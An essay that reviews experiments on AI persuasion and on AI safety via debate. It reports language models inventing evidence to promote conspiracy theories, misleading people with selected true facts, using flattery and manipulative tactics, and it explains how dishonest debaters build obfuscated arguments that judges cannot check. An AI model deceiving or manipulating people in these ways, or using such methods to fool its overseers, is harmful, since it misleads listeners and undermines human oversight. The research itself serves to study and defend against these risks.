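An AI can produce a relevant fact in less than a second, faster than any human debater can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used four experiments with 18,978 conversations to test how much of an advantage this speed is. They did not tell the 6,923 listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

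One group of human persuaders consisted of the best performers among 1,154 online workers who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and were paid to spend about eight hours researching them. A third consisted of 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The most successful members of each of these groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

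After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the listener, and read what the AI would have said at any point. The table compares each group's effect with that of a neutral chat about something else.

| Persuaders | Effect on listeners | AI's lead |
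|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The debaters' gain from coaching was small enough to be due to chance. In the first two experiments, the highest estimated persuasive effect for any individual human was 9.9 percentage points, while AI averaged 13.9. Of the listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human groups.

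This is superhuman persuasion at one task, changing strangers' opinions about policy in a short text conversation. It fulfils the weakest version of Sam Altman's forecast. It also counts against McKenna's doubt that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, though opinions on policy are rarely firm convictions.

The rules may have exaggerated the gap a little. To keep AI-written text out, the researchers stopped people from pasting in prepared answers, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A friend or a family doctor might also do better than any stranger.

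### The same AI at human speed

Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations still lasted between six and seven exchanges, but they contained about 12 checkable claims rather than 37.

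Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims predicted only 75%. Human and AI persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasive effect once claim density was controlled for. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

Thirteen averages are not many, however, and slowing the AI changed more than the number of claims. On a 100-point scale, listeners rated the slower AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also rated it 6 to 7 points lower for how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation, but 7.5 points higher for how human it seemed.

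That last change could matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. All the replies came from a language model, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose position they think is fixed. If the slower AI seemed more human, listeners may have argued back more, which would have reduced its effect even if it had made just as many claims. Long, rapid messages may also leave people less opportunity to object.

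The debaters' results suggest that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised their total by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their points more carefully or had skills that claim density does not measure.

Volume also only partly explains GPT-4's persuasiveness in an earlier contest, in which it tried to persuade people to make changes such as going vegan. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as human persuaders and made more arguments. It also used more long words, which perhaps made it seem more authoritative. But one of its main strengths was practical help, such as naming particular vegan brands, which is useful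 to a listener whether or not the length of the message impresses her.

### Money, signatures and the passage of time

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each listener a £1 bonus and had a persuader ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. Claude was prompted to explain what individual donations achieve, which is closer to rational persuasion than to manipulation if the explanations were true.

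A method that changes opinions may not be the best way to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the most effective at changing opinions but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine every strategy raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

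A condition's effect on opinion was almost unrelated to its effect on signing, with correlations of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. But the second figure comes from only eight strategies, so the true correlation could plausibly be 0.7. Those strategies also differed little in the signatures they produced, which left little variation to explain.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mainly from people who already did. This is a better reason to separate opinion from action. It also suggests that the AI mostly got people to act on beliefs they already held, rather than merely to comply. Sometimes it just helped them plan when and how to act. Other strategies put more pressure on them, for example by leading them step by step towards a pledge or asking them to imagine regretting inaction.

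These effects mostly faded within months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the contests with human persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Still, an average change of 1.9 pp so long after a single conversation suggests that people were not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

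### Telling a model to manipulate

Each of these experiments either mainly told the AI to argue from information or compared various techniques without trying to separate evidence from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, getting people to put imaginary savings into a risky fund, or making them prefer one of two fictitious food supplements. In one version they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, while in the other they named no tactics and told it not to deceive people or make things up. A third group of participants read cards that favoured one side.

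Akbulut and colleagues used another model to check the conversations about policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had not.

Telling the model to manipulate people usually made no detectable difference. Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes in each of three subjects, and the instruction clearly helped in only two of the twelve cases. In finance, it made people more likely to strengthen a preference they already had, and in health, it made them more likely to switch sides. Neither version of the model consistently beat the cards in health, where participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable.

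Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs. Disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about the listener's surroundings were associated with more change. The result for guilt fits the meta-analysis in which messages that blamed the listener persuaded less than those that did not. But a model may appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting, so the guilt may not be what makes persuasion fail. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many such correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance.

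The experiment compared two levels of manipulation, so its result does not show that evidence persuades at least as well as manipulation. Even the version without instructions to manipulate had a hidden goal, argued for one side and used manipulative tactics in nearly one reply in eleven. Each conversation included at least five replies. If tactics were equally likely in every reply, 37% of five-reply conversations in this version would contain at least one, compared with 84% in the other.

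The cards do not provide a clean comparison either, because they were also one-sided and reading a card differs from having a conversation in many ways. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the model manipulated people more in finance and health, where the instruction sometimes helped. A fair test would need one model that presented accurate evidence from both sides, openly stated its aim and used none of the tactics.

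The results are evidence against the simple view that a few words appealing to fear or guilt will overpower an ordinary listener. They don't show what a skilled manipulator could achieve, because the model used no recognised tactic in about 70% of its replies even when told to manipulate.

### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why a speaker who makes more claims might be more persuasive, and say that their data can't distinguish between them. The claims may add up, as several failed eye tests do. Different people may respond to different points, so a speaker who makes more points is more likely to include one that matters to a particular listener. Or listeners may treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, as the mother might if her son brought forty studies of older drivers.

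If the listener is persuaded because the claims together support the conclusion, or because she finds one of them convincing, she is responding to reasons. This is rational persuasion, even if the claims are false and mislead her. But if she is impressed by the number of claims, their content hardly matters, and any 37 plausible statements would have the same effect. A speaker who deliberately exploited this would be manipulating her.

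The small benefit from personal information makes it less likely that persuasion depends mainly on making the right point for each listener. A listener's own explanation of her view should show what matters to her, yet giving it to the model barely helped. Even if persuasion does depend mainly on making the right point, adding more claims would soon become pointless. Suppose each claim has a 9% chance of being the one that changes a given listener's mind. Twelve claims would then persuade 68% of such listeners and 37 would persuade 97%, which roughly matches the gap between the slowed AI and the ordinary one. Another hundred claims could persuade only the remaining 3%.

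Listeners' failure to notice false claims does not prove that they respond only to quantity. In the contests with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. But someone who carefully adds up reasons without being able to check them will count the false ones too. The experiments gave people a rapid stream of claims and about 14 minutes, so their failure to check shows little about how well they would do with more time and a way to look things up.

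How long the effects last could help to distinguish between the explanations. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that changes of mind fade sooner when people rely on cues. If AI persuaded mainly by impressing people with quantity, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. But 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This is mild evidence against that explanation, but both figures are too uncertain to be conclusive.

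Differences in prior knowledge are less helpful for explaining why AI is persuasive. AI's lead was 5.4 percentage points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Well-informed people may already have heard many of the facts, may already know the argument that would move them, or may be less impressed by a long list. An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the number of claims constant while replacing the relevant ones with true but weak ones. If people changed their minds just as much, the number of claims would explain the persuasion.

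A model that could produce 37 claims for one side of a question can usually produce 37 for the other, so the number of claims is almost no evidence about which side is right, as with the favourable trials of the sleep remedy.

### What a plateau would mean

If the next few generations of models do no better than 14 pp in experiments like these, that would be good evidence that extra skill no longer helps much in a short text conversation about politics with a paid stranger. It would be much weaker evidence of a ceiling on persuasion in general, because the format may cause the plateau. The effect of single messages had nearly stopped growing at around 6 pp, and conversations then produced effects well above that.

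Reading speed may limit how persuasive AI can be in the current format. The AI's conversations averaged 6.5 exchanges, or about 1,900 words from the model, which takes most people about eight minutes to read. Going from 12 claims to 37 increased persuasion by 4.2 percentage points. If persuasion keeps rising by the same amount each time the number of claims triples, another 4.2 points would require about 114 claims and some 25 minutes of reading. Few people would choose to read for that long, so the effect could level off for lack of reading time rather than lack of model skill.

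A plateau could also mean that the models had no more evidence to present, since on many policy questions the facts do not justify certainty. In that case, the limit would vary by issue, and a better model would still persuade people more wherever it found important evidence they had missed. To test this, researchers would have to estimate how much the available evidence should change a well-informed person's view, which none of these experiments did.

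*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people stayed partly anchored to their original opinions even after repeated exposure to arguments from language models. It also found that some people were more easily persuaded, particularly those who trusted the models more. Over repeated conversations, the average change in opinion could therefore level off while a minority continued to change their minds.

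A plateau would reveal least about manipulation, because most of the prompts asked for facts and evidence, the topics were rarely personal, and the researchers had to avoid causing serious harm. No model spent months gaining a lonely person's trust or timed its appeal to follow a bereavement. If Gemini's results stopped improving, this might be because it seldom tried to manipulate anyone.

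## Whether one speaker persuades better with the truth

A language model can usually produce as many claims for one side of a question as for the other, so the truth will help it only if people find a true case more convincing. The truth advantage is the extra persuasive effect, if any, of arguing for a true claim rather than a false one with equal skill and effort. If this advantage is large, even a very skilled speaker will struggle to lead people far from the evidence.

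Philosophers have long hoped that truth is more persuasive than falsehood. Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* that what is true and just is naturally stronger than its opposite. Milton, arguing against censorship in 1644, doubted that truth had ever lost to falsehood in a fair contest. But John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), called it sentimental to think that truth has a special power to survive persecution, and argued that its real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it. Milton had open debate in mind, but if truth is more persuasive, that would matter most to a listener who hears only one speaker.

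The modern argument is that true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. Someone defending a false claim must leave things out or make things up, and the inventions may contradict each other or something the listener knows. But a deceptive speaker can also invent a statistic as striking as they like. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that such a speaker can choose whatever will convince the listener, whether or not it is true.

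### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). An AI model then tried to either promote or debunk the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so debunking nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

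In the first of four studies, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model promoted a claim and fell by 12.1 when it debunked one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second study. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour after GPT-4o offered invented evidence.

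Participants in both studies rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's, and said it gave them more new information. They may have liked its arguments partly because it agreed with something they already half believed.

Debunking did produce more very large changes. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Some of this gap may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average. Someone who starts at 65 has room to fall by 40 points but not to rise by that much.

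The false beliefs were also easy to undo. The researchers told everyone in the promotion group that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI then rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. Outside an experiment, few people who are misled get both a correction within minutes and an admission from whoever misled them.

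The truth had a clearer advantage in what people would say publicly. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Grok 4 each raised it by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful in public because being wrong can damage their reputation.

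This line of research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. Many well-known conspiracy theories are decades old, so a model can draw on a large body of evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking when much less evidence was available, in the days after the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The debunking chats lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points after each event, compared with a chat about something else. They also worked better than a list of the known facts.

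After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nobody knew anything about the gunman, the AI used less evidence than it did in conversations about older theories, and more often urged caution or asked people what would change their minds. Debunking can therefore work without many facts, though it may work less well. The people in these experiments already believed their theories, so the 7 points are not directly comparable with the 12 points among people who were unsure.

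### Misleading people with accurate claims

In their third study, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6. The table compares this version with others that were free to invent evidence. The last column gives the share of pro-theory claims that an automated fact-checker judged false.

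| Model | Fall in belief after debunking | Rise in belief after promotion | False claims in promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 11.0 | 4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 88.6% |

Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory as asked. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed accurate facts, and those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect, or nearly 8 points. On these figures, the weaker arguments in the other 85% account for nearly half of the reduction, though Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to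 the conversations that lowered belief.

A rise of nearly 8 points is still a lot for a speaker who has to defend a false theory with accurate claims. A few of the claims were false despite the instruction, but belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations. The AI seems to have misled people mainly by choosing which true things to tell them. For example, someone arguing that the moon landings were faked can truthfully say that NASA lost the original tapes of the first landing, and leave out that broadcasters kept recordings.

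Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead. It works the same way as the sleep-remedy company's leaflet, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will find nothing wrong. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that paltering can be as effective as lying. They had language models write news articles that used selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. The fabricated articles changed readers' opinions a lot, but no more than the articles that only selected facts from mainstream reports.

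Results from the newer models also show that more lying does not always mean more persuasion. When promoting a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims less than half as often as Gemini 3 Pro but raised belief in the theory more.

By contrast, when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Developers can therefore build a model that favours the truth, but this advantage depends on how the speaker behaves, so it doesn't help listeners if someone else chooses a more obedient model.

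### Quizzes with right and wrong answers

Quiz questions allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can assign a persuader the right or the wrong answer at random. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers discussed ten questions with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each won £10. Some of the wrong answers were made up. For example, one question asked whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh", an invented people, had no written language, and a persuader could be assigned to argue for the Shiamesh.

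Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. Most of each gap reflects what people knew or guessed beforehand rather than how much more persuasive the truth is, since those who took the quiz alone got 70% right.

Compared with people who took the quiz alone, quiz takers were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer in the first case and halved them in the second. Human persuaders shifted accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. After prior knowledge was taken into account, neither Claude nor the human persuaders were detectably more persuasive when arguing for the right answer.

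### Advisers who are always wrong

A listener who can't judge a claim might still judge the speaker by his record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this. Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In both groups it agreed with each participant on two of the four, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them.

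In one experiment, the adviser used the fifth conversation to argue against the correct answer that the participant was surest of. Participants were 95% confident in these answers on average. Among participants who had received no feedback on the earlier questions, 48% switched to the wrong answer if the adviser had always been wrong before and 38% if it had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had been told the right answer after each earlier conversation, 21% switched if the adviser had always been wrong and 67% if it had always been right.

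People were even easier to mislead when they were unsure. In another experiment without feedback, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been especially unsure of. Participants ended up agreeing with the adviser 89% of the time when it had always been wrong before, and 90% of the time when it had always been right.

Participants who followed the adviser had good reason to think that someone else might know better, because about 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Many of the conversations also lasted only a minute or so. Participants earned nothing for being right, and they might have thought harder with more at stake.

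More worryingly, participants who got no feedback resisted wrong answers more than right ones in the early conversations, but this did not make them warier of the adviser in the last one. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even participants who learned that the adviser had been wrong every time thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to be deliberately misleading them.

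### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage among people who were confident at the start. They pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have influenced the result. Among people who were initially 50% confident, they estimated that an AI arguing against the participant's answer would succeed 83% of the time if that answer was wrong and 82% if it was right. For people who were 90% confident, the figures were 77% and 60%. The truth advantage was about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 at 90%.

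Stubbornness alone doesn't explain this, because people who were confident and wrong gave way nearly as often as people who were unsure. People who were confident and right presumably often knew why, and could see where the adviser's argument went wrong. The advantage also disappeared when the AI gave an answer without discussing it, which suggests that people needed to hear the argument to find its flaws.

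The AI may also have argued less well for wrong answers. It abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had to defend the right one. Excluding these conversations did not weaken the link with confidence. Still, the AI would usually have given the right answer anyway, and a model might be more persuasive when it defends the answer it was trained to give, whether or not that answer is true.

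Human persuaders appeared to depend on the truth more than GPT-5 did. In the last experiment, which gave feedback after each conversation, people persuaded the listener 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but people succeeded only 26% of the time when they had to argue for a wrong answer that they had themselves rejected. If people find it hard to defend what they do not believe, that difficulty may explain some of the power that Aristotle saw in truth.

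### Flattery

Of the tactics Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most closely linked to success. When an AI adviser flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high. If the adviser would otherwise succeed 70% of the time, this would raise its success rate to about 85%. A compliment is not evidence about a physics question, so if flattery really has this effect, it is manipulation.

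However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. They controlled for the length of the participant's opening message and whether it disagreed with the adviser, but they could not rule out this possibility. Acknowledging the participant's point of view, as in "that's a common thought", was linked to failure, probably in part because advisers do it when someone is resisting.

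Persuasion does not require flattery. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions. GPT-5 still persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation.

### What the listener can check

These results make most sense if truth helps a speaker only to the extent that the listener can check what she hears. When ordinary GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it made about 13 checkable claims in a typical conversation. If it was promoting a theory, roughly three of them were false. A listener who recognises one false claim in twenty has a 14% chance of catching at least one of the three, while one who recognises half of all false claims has an 88% chance. When the speaker uses only true claims, the listener has to notice what is missing, which usually requires knowing more.

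In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as experts in a subject resisted no better than others, though people who enjoyed thinking hard resisted better. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people judge headlines or trivia before and after an AI told them whether each was true. Some people also received a short explanation written by GPT-3, a much older model. After a deceptive explanation, people who thought they knew more about a false headline's subject tended to believe the headline more.

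People did notice some bad reasoning. A deceptive explanation was less effective at making a false headline believable when its conclusion didn't follow from its premises. A reader can check whether a conclusion follows without knowing any facts about the subject.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did. This may not mean that deception persuades better, because an honest explanation has less to change if the reader is already right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and one of their trivia examples has its labels reversed, treating "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive.

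Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, reached the opposite conclusion in four experiments with 4,607 people. According to Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, people or GPT-3.5 wrote short messages based on information that was supposed to be true, information supposed to be false, or whatever they liked. The truthful messages changed readers' beliefs more, and the false ones often made readers believe the claim less.

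These experiments test something slightly different, because they varied whether the information in the message was true, whereas Costello and colleagues mainly varied which conclusion the AI defended. A writer who has to rely on false information cannot mix in the true details that would make a lie plausible. A short message also gives the reader few claims to judge and the writer no chance to explain away the reader's doubts in later replies.

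*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* analyses 40,968 ratings of single statements about climate change and similarly reports that people found false statements less persuasive than true ones and agreed with them less. Prior knowledge may explain this result, since many participants had probably heard some of the true statements before. The studies therefore differ more on how often a skilled speaker will use falsehoods that people recognise than on whether people can reject them.

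None of these experiments shows how much extra time would help. The quiz takers had three minutes per question, and the researchers didn't let them search the web. Conversations about conspiracy theories typically lasted five to ten minutes. The truth may be more persuasive at home, where a listener can look things up. But that requires her to think a claim is worth checking, and a speaker who seems knowledgeable and friendly gives her little reason to check.

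## Whether opposing speakers restore the advantage of truth

A listener who can't check an argument herself might get help from someone who wants the speaker to lose. Suppose the man who wants his mother to stop driving brings forty studies of older drivers, and his sister, who thinks their mother drives well, has read them all. The sister can point to the worst mistake in them, and her brother can respond. Their mother then has to judge only whether it is a mistake, instead of checking all forty studies.

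*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using such contests to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The contest is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

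In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that his passport won't arrive in time, and then prefers Alaska until Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge may feel certain at every stage, so he should stop only when neither speaker thinks another statement would change his mind. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument, but if both speakers choose their best replies, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

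### What perfect play would achieve

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are really 25. Bob asks how many are in each half. The true figures are 15 and 10, so Alice has to inflate one of them, and Bob picks that half and asks again. After about seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge can see that 91 is 7 times 13. For a count up to a million, about twenty rounds would be enough, and the judge would still only have to do some addition and test one number.

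Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from the theory of computation. With one adviser, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle questions whose solutions are easy to check once the adviser supplies them, as with a completed sudoku. With two opposing speakers, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is far larger than the class she can settle with one adviser.

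The result assumes that both speakers play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes in her quick calculations. Bob can expose the lie about primes only if he knows which half contains it. The speakers also need some evidence that neither can fake. They can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. A listener who hears two contradictory statistics and can't look up either one has much the same problem.

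In a small test of the idea, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% of the time when two AI debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, though they could not falsify any.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried debate with human speakers and judges, mostly on physics questions. *Debate update* describes several tricks that dishonest debaters used and the rules Barnes and Christiano added to stop them. For example, if a debater made only true statements that gave a false impression, the opponent could challenge whether the statements supported the conclusion. This is an advantage over checking claims one at a time, because each true statement would pass.

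They found no rule that stopped what they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest speaker gives an argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. Both speakers know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. A judge who checks five steps at random has only a one in twenty chance of finding it. If she thought the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed, five clean checks should raise her confidence that it is sound only from 50% to about 51%.

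The judge can't just reject such arguments, because an honest speaker may also need 100 steps. In both cases, one speaker says the argument is very probably sound and the other says there must be a mistake in it somewhere. Every step she checks in the honest argument will be correct, as will almost every step in the dishonest one.

A cleaner example uses a very large number whose factors nobody knows. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest speaker claims that it has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it. The honest speaker knows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying which one might require a calculation that neither speaker can do.

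According to Barnes and Christiano, a dishonest debater can build such arguments without planning where the error will be. He picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if his answer were wrong. He argues that this claim is true and implies his answer, then repeats the process. If his answer is wrong, he will end up with many false claims that sound like an honest person's, and his opponent may be unable to tell which claims are false.

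### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) introduced a form of debate that reduces the work an honest debater must do but requires the debaters to write out the whole argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a method that keeps debates short and doesn't require anyone to find the flaw in an argument. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

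1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim in question.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller ones that would together establish it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover chooses one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
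5. The prover breaks that claim up in turn, and they continue until a human can judge what is left.

The prover scores by correctly predicting the direction of an error, and larger errors score more. In each round, the error is the gap between the estimator's probability for a claim and what its probabilities for the parts imply. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities. Later rounds count for more, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

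Faced with the flawed 100-step argument, the estimator can say that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. This is consistent, since exactly one step is false. Whichever step the prover picks will almost certainly be true, so the estimator's probability for it will be off by only one percentage point, and the prover will gain almost nothing. (In practice the steps would have to come a few at a time, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round.)

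Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove two results in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. First, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with not much more computing power that limits the prover's average score to roughly what it earns from its correct answers. Second, an honest prover that can answer every smaller claim correctly is guaranteed a minimum average score against any estimator, but only if its argument is stable.

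An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong for there to be no majority, so an estimator that was certain there was none would have to give each favourable study, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. If all 40 are sound, the prover can pick one and expose a large error in the estimator's judgment. By contrast, if a proof has 100 necessary steps, a dishonest estimator could reject it, even if it is valid, by giving each step just a 1% chance of being wrong.

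The method therefore protects the judge from fragile false arguments but also rejects fragile true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs separately, leaving debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments for the true answer.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the 2026 revision corrects it. Even the corrected guarantees apply to average scores, so the judge can still be misled on a particular question. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, and its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers. Developers would therefore have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

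Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. The two settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find. However, their models had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it is not surprising that they failed to reason well.

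### How human judges do

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 contested claims about COVID-19. The researchers chose 68 judges from a pool of 650 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In 448 sessions, a judge questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers and cited sources. In another 448, the judge questioned a single copy that argued for an answer chosen at random. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

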